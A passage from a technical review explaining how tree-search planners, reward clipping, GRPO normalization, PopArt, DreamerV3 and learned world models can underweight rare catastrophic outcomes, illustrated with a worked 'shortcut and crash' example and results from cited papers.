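Kim and colleagues varied the ordinary costs between 10 and 100 and the probability of the catastrophe between 0 and 10%. Adaptive UCB beat both UCB1 and ordinary Thompson sampling in 73% of these settings, and the mixture model did so in 78%. When only one arm could lead to the catastrophe, UCB1 with a small constant often did slightly better than adaptive UCB and the mixture model, because the choice was easy.

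In the minefield task, a rover crossed a grid of seven by five cells, moving only up or right, with mines in about a tenth of the cells. Each mine had its own probability of exploding, between 0 and 10%, and an explosion carried a penalty of 10,000. The penalty for an ordinary move was between 10 and 110 on average. Across a hundred random minefields, UCB1 with c = 100 stayed far from the best possible return however many simulations it ran. The other methods performed about equally well with enough simulations, but adaptive UCB and the mixture model did better with few.

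The aircraft task was more realistic. Five unmanned aircraft shared an area about a mile across, and one had lost its GPS signal. The planner had to reroute that aircraft, with a reward of 100 for each waypoint and a penalty of 10,000 if it came too close to another aircraft. Kim and colleagues ran POMCP with each selection rule over a hundred scenarios and compared each rule's return with the mean of all the rules. They then measured how much splitting improved each rule.

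| Selection rule | Return relative to the mean | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1, c = 100 | −72% | 7% |
| UCB1, c = 10,000 | +17% | 8% |
| UCB1, best single constant | +18% | not reported |
| Thompson sampling | −15% | 2% |
| Adaptive UCB | +24% | 16% |
| Thompson sampling with mixture model | +28% | 12% |

Adaptive UCB did better than the best single constant because it could explore widely in the parts of a search tree near a danger and use a small constant elsewhere. Splitting changed the computing time by no more than about 10%, but Kim and colleagues found the method sensitive to where the copying begins.

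All three remedies require some advance knowledge of the catastrophe. The designer has to choose a large constant to match it, give the mixture model its approximate size, or define what counts as getting close to it. Even with that knowledge, the mixture model would do little about a crash that has never appeared. Under the starting assumptions Kim and colleagues used, after a hundred safe rollouts of the shortcut, the model would put the crash probability below the break-even point in about 96% of draws. Splitting could help with a crash that follows a skid and a spin, but not with one that happens in a single step, because there is no earlier stage to copy.

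### Scenarios that all actions share

DESPOT, the planner of Ye and colleagues, draws K *scenarios* before it searches. Each scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of random numbers that settles every later chance event, so the scenario and the actions together determine exactly what happens. DESPOT tries every sequence of actions against the same K scenarios, so its tree grows as |A|^D × K. The tree in sparse sampling grows as |A|^D × C^D, which is usually far larger. Ye and colleagues found that 500 scenarios can be enough for some very large problems, and ran the method in real time on a self-driving golf cart among pedestrians.

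Sharing scenarios makes comparisons between actions fairer, because no action looks worse just because its samples were unlucky. But a danger missing from the scenarios is missing from the whole tree. Five hundred scenarios miss a one-in-a-thousand event 60.6% of the time, and searching them for longer does not help, whereas running MCTS for longer draws new samples. Sampling can also miss a hidden fact about the present. DESPOT and POMCP both represent the agent's uncertainty about the current state by a set of sampled states, so if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of ice on the road, the sampled states may all be ice-free.

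Scenarios separate as soon as the agent observes different things. With five equally likely observations at each step, 500 scenarios split into branches of about 100 after one step, 20 after two and 4 after three. A policy chosen using four scenarios can easily suit only those four, which Ye and colleagues call overfitting. To counter this, they subtract a penalty for the policy's size from its estimated value, so the planner keeps to a simple default policy unless departing from it does enough better in the scenarios. If the default is to wait, the penalty may keep an agent from taking a shortcut just because it was safe in four scenarios, but it offers no such protection if the default is to drive on.

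Ye and colleagues prove that, if a problem has a good policy of size |π|, on the order of |π| ln(|π||A||Z|) scenarios are enough, where |A| is the number of actions and |Z| is the number of possible observations. The formula omits constant factors, and a crash is no easier to sample when the good policy is very simple, such as waiting. IS-DESPOT, a later version, uses importance sampling to include more dangerous events in the scenarios.

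### Planning for the likeliest outcome

Some planners remove unlikely outcomes on purpose. Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan described one of these, FF-Replan, in 2007. Its simplest version keeps only the most likely outcome of each action and passes the resulting problem, which no longer involves chance, to FF, a fast conventional planner. The agent follows the plan until something unexpected happens, then plans again from where it is. This approach won the 2004 international probabilistic planning competition.

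FF-Replan treats the shortcut as certain to give a reward of +1, however much computing it does. The rule has no fixed probability threshold, so an action that succeeds with probability 0.6 and destroys the agent with probability 0.4 also counts as certain to succeed. *POrTAL* (2025) also notes that FF-Replan plans to reach a goal, whereas MCTS and POMCP try to maximize reward.

Replanning works well when the agent can recover from surprises. Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux argued in 2007 that agents could recover in many competition problems. They called a problem "probabilistically interesting" if reasoning about probabilities beats replanning on it. Such problems contain dead ends that the agent can avoid by planning ahead. The shortcut is one example, since replanning cannot help the agent after a crash.

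Restoring the unlikely outcomes is not enough by itself. Another version of FF-Replan keeps every outcome but treats each as a separate action, so the planner can just choose safe passage. *Hindsight optimization* accounts for the probabilities better. It samples all the random outcomes in advance, finds the best plan for them, and repeats this many times, then takes the first action with the best average value. Ye and colleagues note that such planners have done well in competitions. Helmert and Keller point out that each plan benefits from knowing the random outcomes in advance. At the junction, the planner takes the shortcut whenever it is safe and waits when it is not. It therefore values the junction at 0.999 when the true value is 0, and unlimited sampling will not correct the error. DESPOT avoids this error by using a single policy for all the sampled scenarios.

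RFF, which won the 2008 competition, first planned for likely outcomes. It then added plans for unexpected states until the estimated chance of reaching a state without a plan fell below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.01, it could stop without planning for the crash.

### Probability cut-offs and progressive widening

A planner can also stop following any path whose probability falls below a cut-off, which is a form of explicit probability discounting. Beam search, which language models use to keep only the most promising continuations, works similarly. Omitting branches with a total probability of m can change the value of a plan by at most m times the range of possible returns. To keep this error within one point in the shortcut example, a planner can omit branches with a total probability of no more than 1 in 10,001.

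The probability of a path shrinks at every step, so a cut-off also limits how deep the search goes. With ten equally likely outcomes per step, every path has a probability of only 0.001 after three steps, even if its events are ordinary. In the version of the crash that begins with a skid, the path probability is 0.1 at the skid, 0.01 at the spin and 0.001 at the crash, so a cut-off of 0.005 stops the search at the spin. The planner still accounts for the danger if it has a good estimate of the spin's value, about −999, but ignores it if it assigns the spin a value of zero.

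A planner would do better to consider a branch's probability and possible loss together. Ross and colleagues report that the best planners in their comparison concentrate on outcomes that are both likely and uncertain in value. If a planner multiplies probability by uncertainty, a branch with a probability of 0.001 and an uncertainty of 10,000 points gets a priority of 10, ahead of a near-certain branch with an uncertainty of one point. The planner's estimate of uncertainty must still include the possibility of so large a loss.

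Some guarantees for tree search rule out very rare outcomes by assumption. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) bounds the error of a modified POMCP after any number of simulations. For problems with discrete observations, however, the paper assumes that every possible observation has at least some fixed minimum probability, and the constants in the bound depend on this minimum.

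Continuous problems need a different limit. If an outcome is a position measured to many decimal places, every sample is new, so the planner never visits the same state twice. *Progressive widening* lets the number of outcomes under an action grow only slowly with the number of visits, n, often as kn^α, where k and α are chosen constants. With k = 2 and α = 0.5, 10,000 visits allow 200 outcomes. In the simplest version, the planner draws a new outcome only when the limit allows and otherwise revisits an old one. It therefore makes only about 200 draws in 10,000 visits and misses the crash 82% of the time, whereas with 10,000 draws it would almost never miss it.

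*Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) describes POMCPOW, an extension of POMCP that uses progressive widening for continuous observations. Kong and Indelman's alternative, Voro-POMCPOW, divides the observations into regions and still samples from the original distribution. A rare observation therefore always has a place in the tree, though it may share it with similar common observations.

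### Recent planners for rare losses

*Beyond Expected Values* presents two planning methods that store the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of only the average. In its tests, planners that kept averages repeatedly chose risky routes, while the new planners, which maximize conditional value at risk, suffered fewer catastrophes. Ordinary planners remained competitive on average return, and the paper attributes the improvement to preserved information about bad outcomes, "not better exploration". Storing every sampled return does not help a planner that never sampled the catastrophe. One of the new methods starts with a small weight on every value in a fixed grid, so unseen losses initially affect its estimates, but they do so equally for every action.

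*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) treats safety as a separate cost and limits its average over the worst outcomes. The paper's guarantee requires many more visits to each state in the tree when the outcomes to be controlled are rarer. For one type of cost, with a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 148,000 visits per state to control the worst 10% of outcomes and 1.5 billion to control the worst 0.1%.

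The second method, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin to the estimated risk. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so a little-tested state looks more dangerous than its samples suggest. This is the reverse of the UCB bonus. The margin remains even if no sample has shown any harm, and the designer has to set its size at the start.

In a simulated highway task, W-MCTS had an average cost of 0.24 over the worst 10% of outcomes, compared with 0.70 for ordinary MCTS. It also earned a higher reward, 0.84 compared with 0.41. Ordinary MCTS is designed only to maximize reward, so its much lower reward suggests that it searched poorly and that W-MCTS's caution explains only part of the difference. Harm was also common in this task, since ordinary MCTS had an average cost of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

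*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) modifies sparse sampling for cases where the simulator is wrong. Its planner chooses actions that would still do well if the true probabilities differed somewhat from the simulator's. On two test problems with incorrect simulators, the planner had substantially fewer catastrophic failures than ordinary sparse sampling and earned higher returns.

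## What reward clipping and normalization do to rare large penalties

An agent that experiences the crash at its true frequency can still learn to take the shortcut. Most training programs rescale rewards, errors or updates to keep learning stable, and several common ways of doing this shrink a rare large penalty so much that the shortcut looks worthwhile.

### Why training programs rescale

Most current agents store their estimates in a neural network, which uses the same adjustable weights for every state. After each sample, the program compares the network's estimate with a target, such as the observed return, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *gradient*, scaled by a step size, determines the direction and size of this change. With the usual squared-error loss, the change is proportional to the error, so an unexpected crash moves the weights about 10,000 times as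 far as a one-point surprise. With a step size suited to ordinary outcomes, one crash can spoil the estimates for unrelated states, but a step size small enough for the crash makes the agent learn everything else very slowly.

Rewards also differ in size from task to task. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, measured the typical gradient size in each of 57 Atari games. With the games' real scores, it varied by more than six orders of magnitude, so any single step size was far too large for some games or far too small for others.

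### Clipped rewards and clipped errors

The simplest remedy is to limit the size of the rewards. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. This let them use one step size for all seven games, but they acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. DQN, the 2015 version of their agent, clips rewards to the range from −1 to +1. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that DQN therefore maximizes how often it scores instead of its total score. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but DQN counts it as +1, the same as a pellet.

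After clipping, one crash cancels only one safe passage. The shortcut's clipped value is +0.998 at the true odds, and it stays positive until half of all attempts end in a crash. Clipping gives the agent a bounded utility function, but designers usually clip rewards for stability, not because they think a crash is only as bad as a safe passage is good.

DQN also clips the error in each update to between −1 and +1. This has the same effect as training with a *Huber loss* of width 1, which grows with the square of the error up to 1 and in a straight line beyond that. A safe passage pulls the estimate v towards +1 in proportion to the distance 1 − v, while a crash pulls it down by one unit, whatever the penalty. The estimate settles where the average pulls balance:

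0.999 × (1 − v) = 0.001 × 1, so v ≈ +0.999.

With a narrow Huber loss and a step size of 0.01, a crash lowers the estimate from +1 to 0.99, whereas the ordinary update lowers it to −99.01. The Huber loss makes the agent learn something close to the median return, which is +1 for the shortcut, even if the designer leaves the rewards unclipped. More data does not reduce this error or the one from clipped rewards.

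### How GRPO loses the size of a penalty

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. After a batch of attempts, they make each action more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which is how much better it turned out than a baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used method of this kind for language models. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and answer i receives the advantage

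Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

where R stands for the group's rewards and std for their standard deviation. The group supplies its own baseline, so the developer does not have to train a second network to predict one.

Suppose that one answer fails and the other G − 1 all earn the same reward, which is higher by D. The mean is D/G below the common reward, so the failure is D(G − 1)/G below the mean. The standard deviation is D√(G − 1)/G. Dividing the first by the second cancels D:

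A(failure) = −√(G − 1).

In a group of 16, GRPO gives a single failure an advantage of −3.87 whether the penalty is one point or a million, and gives each of the others +0.26. Some programs calculate the standard deviation with 15 in place of 16, which changes −3.87 to −3.75, but the size of the penalty still has no effect. A single wait among fifteen safe shortcuts also gets −3.87 because it earned one point less than the others. GRPO therefore discourages the wait as strongly as it would a crash.

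Now suppose that eight of the 16 attempts take the shortcut and eight wait. Only 0.8% of such groups include a crash. The table shows the total advantage of the eight shortcuts, with and without division by the standard deviation. A positive total makes the shortcut more likely in future.

| Crashes in the group | Chance | Total with division | Total without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | +8 | +4 |
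| 1 | 0.79% | −2.06 | −4,996.5 |
| 2 or more | 0.003% | −3.0 or lower | −9,997 or lower |
| Average over all groups | | +7.92 | −36.0 |

With the division, the average update favours the shortcut, although its expected reward is −9.001. A crash has so little influence that, with a very large penalty, the average update would stop favouring the shortcut only if the probability of a crash were at least about 16%.

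Collecting more groups of 16 does not correct the sign, because GRPO normalizes each group separately. Large enough groups do correct it, because nearly all of them contain several crashes and have similar standard deviations, but if half the attempts take the shortcut, each group would need about 7,700 attempts. The same calculation applies to programs that normalize advantages over a whole training batch.

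Even very large groups fail if all the attempts share the same danger, such as ice on the road. In one group out of a thousand, every attempt that takes the shortcut crashes and has an advantage of −1, while in the rest every such attempt is safe and has +1. The shortcut's average advantage is therefore +0.998 for any group size. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that normalizing a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so groups of two give the same average when one attempt takes the shortcut and the other waits.

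### Subtracting the mean without dividing

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing gives extra weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, because their standard deviation is small. The change was meant to correct this weighting and was unrelated to catastrophes. Dr. GRPO also omits GRPO's division by answer length, because that division made the penalties for long wrong answers too light.

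This change gives the average update for the shortcut the right sign, as the last column of the table shows. More generally, if the agent draws its actions at random, the average advantage estimate without the division is (G − 1)/G times the true advantage, or 15/16 of it in a group of 16. Murphy notes that multiplying Dr. GRPO's advantage by G/(G − 1) gives the same result as leave-one-out REINFORCE, which compares each answer with the average of the others.

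The drawback is high variance. More than 99% of groups still push the agent towards the shortcut, and the average is negative only because of the rest. The standard deviation of the total is about 447, more than twelve times its mean. After a hundred groups, there is a 45% chance that no crash has occurred and every update has favoured the shortcut. A crash produces an update about 1,250 times the usual size, which is the kind of jump that rescaling is meant to prevent.

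Dividing by the standard deviation can also strengthen the response to a rare failure when the penalty is small. In a group of 16 with one failure, it enlarges the failure's advantage if the penalty D is below about 4.1 and shrinks it if D is larger. Most studies of GRPO use tasks in which a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. For such tasks, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division makes the advantage of a result that occurs only once nearly three times smaller in a group of eight, and up to ten times smaller in groups of 64 to 128.

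*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes GRPO and Dr. GRPO as having different objectives when groups are large. If q is the probability of a right answer, Dr. GRPO increases q, while GRPO increases 2 arcsin √q. At q = 0.999, 2 arcsin √q rises about 32 times as fast as q, so GRPO puts far more weight than Dr. GRPO on eliminating the last few failures. A developer whose model's failures are all equally bad may well prefer GRPO.

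Dr. GRPO does not remove every bias. Groups in which all answers score the same provide no information, and rare failures seem more common in the groups that remain. A group of 16 that includes a failure has a failure rate of at least 1/16, even if the true rate is 1/1,000. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, in groups with mixed scores, GRPO overestimates the advantage of correct answers to very easy questions, and that dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this bias but does not remove it.

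### Tests of the standard-deviation term

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied a problem similar to the shortcut. They trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to what happened. A model that predicts 99% loses 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. Overconfidence therefore raises the reward slightly in most cases and lowers it much more in the others.

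In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, the questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own true probability of "yes". With GRPO, the model ended up predicting 99%, the highest value allowed, for every category above 50%, and 1% for every category below. The average gap between its predictions and the actual frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed the division by the standard deviation. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model, to predict whether perturbing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

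They traced the overconfidence to how widely the rewards vary within a group. All answers to a question are scored against the same outcome. When a model usually predicts high probabilities, its rewards vary more after a surprising "no" than after an expected "yes". GRPO therefore uses a larger divisor for the losses from a surprise than for the ordinary gains. The shortcut with ice on the road is an extreme case, where the divisor is 5,000 after a crash and 0.5 otherwise.

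When Bereket and Leskovec checked only whether predictions fell on the correct side of 50%, GRPO did about as well as the other methods, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), the division helps when differences in reward reflect real differences in quality, but does harm when rewards are noisy and close together, because it magnifies the noise. Removing it improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a learned model supplied the rewards, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

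None of these papers tests GRPO with a penalty that is both rare and very large. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, surprises were common and the worst possible loss was 4.6. Their result supports the mechanism, but the reversal on the shortcut is only a calculation and still has to be tested in an experiment.

### Clipping the gradient

Many programs also limit the gradient's length just before they update the weights. They scale any gradient longer than a chosen maximum down to that length, keeping its direction. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024), for example, lists limits of 1,000 and 100 for different parts of one agent.

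Gradient clipping can undo the benefit of Dr. GRPO. Suppose the program updates the agent after each group of 16 and limits each update to ten times the ordinary size. A safe group still contributes +4 in favour of the shortcut, but a group with a crash contributes at most −40, so the average is about +3.65. The limit would have to be about 125 times the ordinary size for the average to have the correct sign.

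Larger batches solve this problem because the program clips the gradient after averaging it over the batch. With a thousand groups per update, 99.97% of batches contain a crash, and one crash is enough to make the averaged update discourage the shortcut. Clipping then shrinks that update without changing its direction.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method on which GRPO is based, uses a different kind of clipping, which limits changes to an action's probability. When a program reuses a batch for several updates, PPO removes the incentive to change that probability further once it has moved by a set fraction, often 20%. This limits what an agent can learn from repeated updates on the same crash. In the prediction experiments, however, Bereket and Leskovec found that this clipping caused no systematic bias.

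### Adaptive scaling in PopArt and DreamerV3

Van Hasselt and colleagues designed PopArt to replace reward clipping. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network on (target − μ)/σ. Whenever μ or σ changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the estimates stay the same in the original units. If β is the rate at which the running figures change, a normalized target can never exceed

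√((1 − β)/β)

in size. With β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100. The first crash after a long series of safe passages therefore counts as roughly −100 in normalized units, whatever the penalty. This is the GRPO result again, with 1/β in place of G. But PopArt keeps the size of the penalty in σ, which jumps from almost 0 to about 100, and multiplies by σ when it converts the estimate back. The large penalty survives, and the shortcut's value can still settle at −9.001.

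Van Hasselt and colleagues tested PopArt on a task in which most targets lay between 0 and 1,023 but every thousandth was 65,535. Without normalization, the network needed a small step size to stay stable on the large targets, so it barely improved between them. With PopArt, the step size could be ten times larger, and the network learned much better. But the large target always came with the same distinctive input, which the network could learn to recognize, whereas the crash on the shortcut comes without warning.

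*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, an algorithm designed to work on many tasks with the same settings. DreamerV3 rescales the returns that train its policy. It measures the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of returns, smooths this range over time, and divides the returns by the smoothed range or by 1, whichever is larger. Hafner and colleagues chose percentiles so that a few extreme returns would not shrink all the others. The crash is too rare to affect either percentile, so if all other returns are 0 or +1, the divisor is 1 and the penalty keeps its full size.

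For some predictions, DreamerV3 also uses a transformation called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

It leaves small numbers almost unchanged but turns −10,000 into −9.21, while +1 becomes 0.69. If a network learns the average of the transformed returns by squared error, it arrives at

0.999 × 0.693 − 0.001 × 9.21 ≈ 0.683,

which converts back to a value of +0.98 for the shortcut. As with reward clipping, more data does not help.

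Hafner and colleagues avoid this error for rewards and returns with a method they call "symexp twohot". The network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, spaced more widely as they get larger, and the program uses those probabilities to average the values in the original units. If the network learns the right probabilities, the shortcut is worth −9.001. The network still has to estimate a very small probability accurately, because the shortcut looks worthwhile if the estimated chance of a crash is below 1 in 10,001. Programmers who borrow only part of DreamerV3 can reintroduce the error. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) adds DreamerV3's methods to PPO and, with twohot switched off, trains the value network by squared error on symlog returns.

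The table compares the methods on the shortcut. The last column gives the crash probability above which an agent would turn against it.

| Method | Effect on the penalty | Result at the true odds | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no rescaling | Preserves it | −9.001 | 0.01% |
| Rewards clipped to [−1, 1] | Shrinks it to −1 | +0.998 | 50% |
| Huber loss of width 1 | Limits its pull to 1 | +0.999 | 50% |
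| Squared error on symlog returns | Shrinks it to −9.21 | +0.98 | 7% |
| Symexp twohot | Preserves it | −9.001 | 0.01% |
| PopArt | Preserves it | −9.001 | 0.01% |
| GRPO, eight shortcuts in a group of 16 | Drops its size | Favours the shortcut | About 16% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | Preserves it | Turns against the shortcut | 0.01% |
| DreamerV3's percentile scaling | Preserves it | Turns against the shortcut | 0.01% |
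| Gradient clipping | Shrinks its update | Depends on limit and batch size | Varies |

### The case for rescaling

Developers have good practical reasons to use these methods. DreamerV3 outperformed specialized algorithms on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a specially designed training curriculum. Hafner and colleagues removed its stabilizing methods one at a time on 14 tasks. Every removal lowered average performance, and each method was critical for some tasks. They report that squared error on large targets can make training diverge, and that Huber losses make it stagnate.

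Training without rescaling can fail almost completely. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent was trained on all 57 Atari games. With unclipped rewards, its median score was 101% of human performance with PopArt and close to 0% without it. With clipped rewards, its median was 110% with PopArt and just under 60% without it. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied the rewards in Catch, a simple game, by a thousand. A standard agent's score fell from 0.993 to 0.002, while the same agent with PopArt scored 0.996.

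Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO can also help training. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small language model to use software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct format. With ordinary GRPO, the model produced the right format 76% of the time. Without the division, it never did, although its accuracy on the task was nearly the same. The paper's own method, which normalizes each reward separately, reached 81%. Separate normalization would not restore the influence of a large crash penalty, however, because each reward's size would still cancel within its group.

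For some tasks, clipping is meant to reduce the influence of rare extreme samples. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) trained two simulated robots to reach a position and hold it. When the speed penalty had a large weight, a few very fast movements dominated the value network's training and performance collapsed. Capping the penalty restored much of the performance.

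Reward clipping also suits many Atari games because, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes, collecting many rewards of any size is usually a good way to play them. When van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with PopArt, the agent did at least as well in 32 of the 57 games, and the median change in score was only +0.4%. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts, and its score rose. In Time Pilot, it went after a valuable mothership, but the agent trained with clipped rewards scored more in the long run by shooting at everything that moved.

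## Rare transitions in learned models of the environment

Keeping the crash penalty at full size doesn't help an agent whose model of the world contains no crashes. Simulating more rollouts doesn't help either, because what the agent knows about rare events depends on the real observations used to build the model.

### Fitting a model and planning inside it

A learning program starts from records, each containing a state, an action, and the state and reward that followed. In a small problem, it can estimate probabilities by counting outcomes. If 500 records of the shortcut include one crash, the model gives the crash a probability of 1/500. In a large problem, the program trains a neural network to give a high probability to what happened next in each record.

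To imagine a rollout, the agent picks an action, draws the next state from the model, and feeds that state back in to draw the one after it. Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a planner that runs N such rollouts for each action and takes the action with the best average. The return it loses compared with any other policy has a limit, which in simplified form is

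loss ≤ 4/(1 − γ) × model error + planning error.

The planning error comes from the finite number of rollouts, their limited length, and the simple policy that the agent follows within them. The model error is the average gap between an action's value in the real environment and its value in the model. Running more or longer rollouts reduces only the planning error. There is a 60.6% chance that 500 records of the shortcut contain no crash, in which case the shortcut is worth exactly +1 in the model. Even a perfect planner would then compute a value of +1, which is off by ten points.

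A model can still join steps from different records into a crash that no single record contains, much as temporal-difference learning does, but each step must appear in at least one record.

Longer rollouts can also add errors. In one of Talvitie's examples, a spaceship shoots at three targets with moving bullseyes. The model's only input is the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, though the model can predict everything else perfectly. Even the model with the lowest possible one-step error produces a slightly wrong second image. Because the model has never trained on such an image, the third image is worse, and within a few steps the targets tend to disappear. Talvitie's remedy is to train the model on its own flawed images, with the real next image as the correct answer. The paper's guarantee for this method covers only deterministic environments. If a real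 coin flip lands heads and the model's simulated flip lands tails, the method counts an error even when the model is perfect, so the method is poorly suited to chance events such as the crash.

Ordinary measures of prediction quality barely change when a model underestimates a rare danger. Suppose a model puts the probability of the crash at 1 in 20,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000. Its average log loss, the usual training measure, is only 0.002 higher than a perfect model's, but the shortcut's estimated value rises from −9.001 to +0.5, so the agent takes it.

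### Estimating what the records never showed

Counting gives the *maximum likelihood* estimate, the probability that makes the observations most likely. For an outcome seen k times in n observations, this is k/n, so an unseen outcome gets zero. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) rejected historical frequencies as a baseline for forecasts of record-breaking weather because such a baseline gives no probability to anything beyond the historical record.

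Laplace smoothing adds one imaginary observation of each possible outcome. With two possible outcomes, the estimated probability of one seen k times in n observations is (k + 1)/(n + 2), or 1/(n + 2) if it has never been seen. This is the expected crash probability given the observations, if every value between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand. After 500 safe passages, the estimated crash probability is 1/502, and the estimated value of the shortcut is about −18.9. An agent would need 10,000 safe passages in a row to value the shortcut above zero, and the chance of that is less than 0.01%.

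This success depends on treating waiting as perfectly safe. If the agent also has 500 uneventful records of waiting and applies the same formula to them, waiting is worth about −19.9, one point less than the shortcut, so the agent takes the shortcut. With 5,000 records of waiting, it would wait. The formula's estimates also depend on how many outcomes the designer lists. With ten possible outcomes instead of two, the nine unseen ones have a combined probability of 9/510, or 1.8%, and an outcome missing from the list has a probability of zero.

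The Good–Turing formula, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, requires no such list. It estimates the total probability of everything unseen as

N₁/n,

where N₁ is the number of outcomes that occurred exactly once. The reasoning is that if one removes each observation in turn and asks whether the others include anything like it, the answer is no for exactly N₁ of the n observations. The next observation should therefore be new about as often.

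Suppose 500 trips over a mountain road include five kinds of incident that happened once each, such as a fallen branch or a loose dog. About 1% of future trips should then bring a new kind of incident, but the formula doesn't estimate how bad it will be. If familiar trips are worth about +1, the road is worth taking only if trips with new kinds of incident are worth more than −99 on average, and the designer has to judge whether they are.

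In the original shortcut example, a batch of 500 safe passages contains one outcome, seen 500 times, so N₁ is zero and the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability is also zero, even though a crash is possible. If the batch contains a single crash, the estimate is 1/500, although no outcome remains unseen. Like the Monte Carlo estimate, the Good–Turing estimate is almost exactly right on average over many batches, but this does not help an agent that has only one. Someone must also decide which observations count as the same outcome. If a state is a list of precise measurements, every observation is new and the estimate is 100%.

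A neural network that outputs probabilities over a list of outcomes normally gives every outcome a probability above zero, even those it never saw in training. The probability of an unseen outcome depends on the network's design and how long it trained, so it is not a principled estimate like Laplace's.

### Deterministic and stochastic models

World models also differ in whether they can represent more than one future. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games without knowing the rules, converts each observation into a hidden state. Its model then computes one next hidden state and one predicted reward for each action. It can still learn that the shortcut's average reward is −9, but it can't distinguish between futures that call for different responses.

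Suppose the shortcut has ice on one day in a thousand, and the agent will see the ice in time to stop. Driving on gives a reward of +1 without ice and −10,000 with it, while stopping always gives −5. An agent that stops only for ice averages 0.994, so it should take the shortcut. But a deterministic model predicts the same hidden state whether or not there is ice, so a planner searching from that state must choose one action for both cases. Driving on averages −9.001 and stopping averages −5, so the planner rejects the shortcut. MuZero's learned value estimates may reduce this error, because they come from real episodes in which the agent could see the ice. A model that kept only the most likely next state would leave out the ice and overestimate the shortcut's value.

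Stochastic MuZero, a later version, adds chance to the model. After each action it draws one of a fixed set of codes, with learned probabilities, and the code determines the next hidden state. The planner can then prepare one response for ice and another for a clear road. The Dreamer algorithms also draw part of each hidden state at random, and they train their policy on imagined rollouts of about 15 steps. DreamerV3 smooths the probabilities of its hidden codes by mixing in 1% of a uniform distribution, so each of 32 alternatives has at least a 0.03% chance. But the network learns what each code stands for from its records, so if no record contains a crash, drawing an improbable code will not produce one.

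Squared-error training makes a model deterministic in another way, because the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the possible futures. For the shortcut, the model would predict a car in a state 99.9% of the way from the unsafe outcome to the safe one, which matches neither.

### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting provides some of the best measurements of this effect. An AI weather model is essentially a world model without actions. It learns from decades of data to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then runs repeatedly on its own output. Van Velthoven and colleagues describe an earlier worldwide assessment, which found that three deterministic AI models underestimated both how often weather records are broken and by how much, and attributed this to an inability to extrapolate. They reply that even a perfect model of the average would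 show the same pattern, because an average is always less extreme than the cases that turned out to be extreme.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*. They compare forecasts that each consist of a group of simulations representing a range of futures, and count how often record heat in 2022 exceeded every simulation in the group. This happened with 39–45% of records for the main European physics-based system, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. It happened with 9–17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for another AI model, WeatherGen.

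Part of any such figure comes from sampling. If a record has a 1% chance under the model, a 50-member forecast will miss it 60.5% of the time even when the model is exactly right. Wessel and colleagues also compared the total number of records with the number forecast. Three days ahead, 1.48 records occurred for every one the physics-based system forecast. After a standard statistical correction that assumes a bell curve, the system forecast too many, and the ratio fell to 0.72. The ratios for the AI models were between 0.94 and 0.97. Both the assumed shape of the distribution and the sample size can therefore distort the forecast of a rare event.

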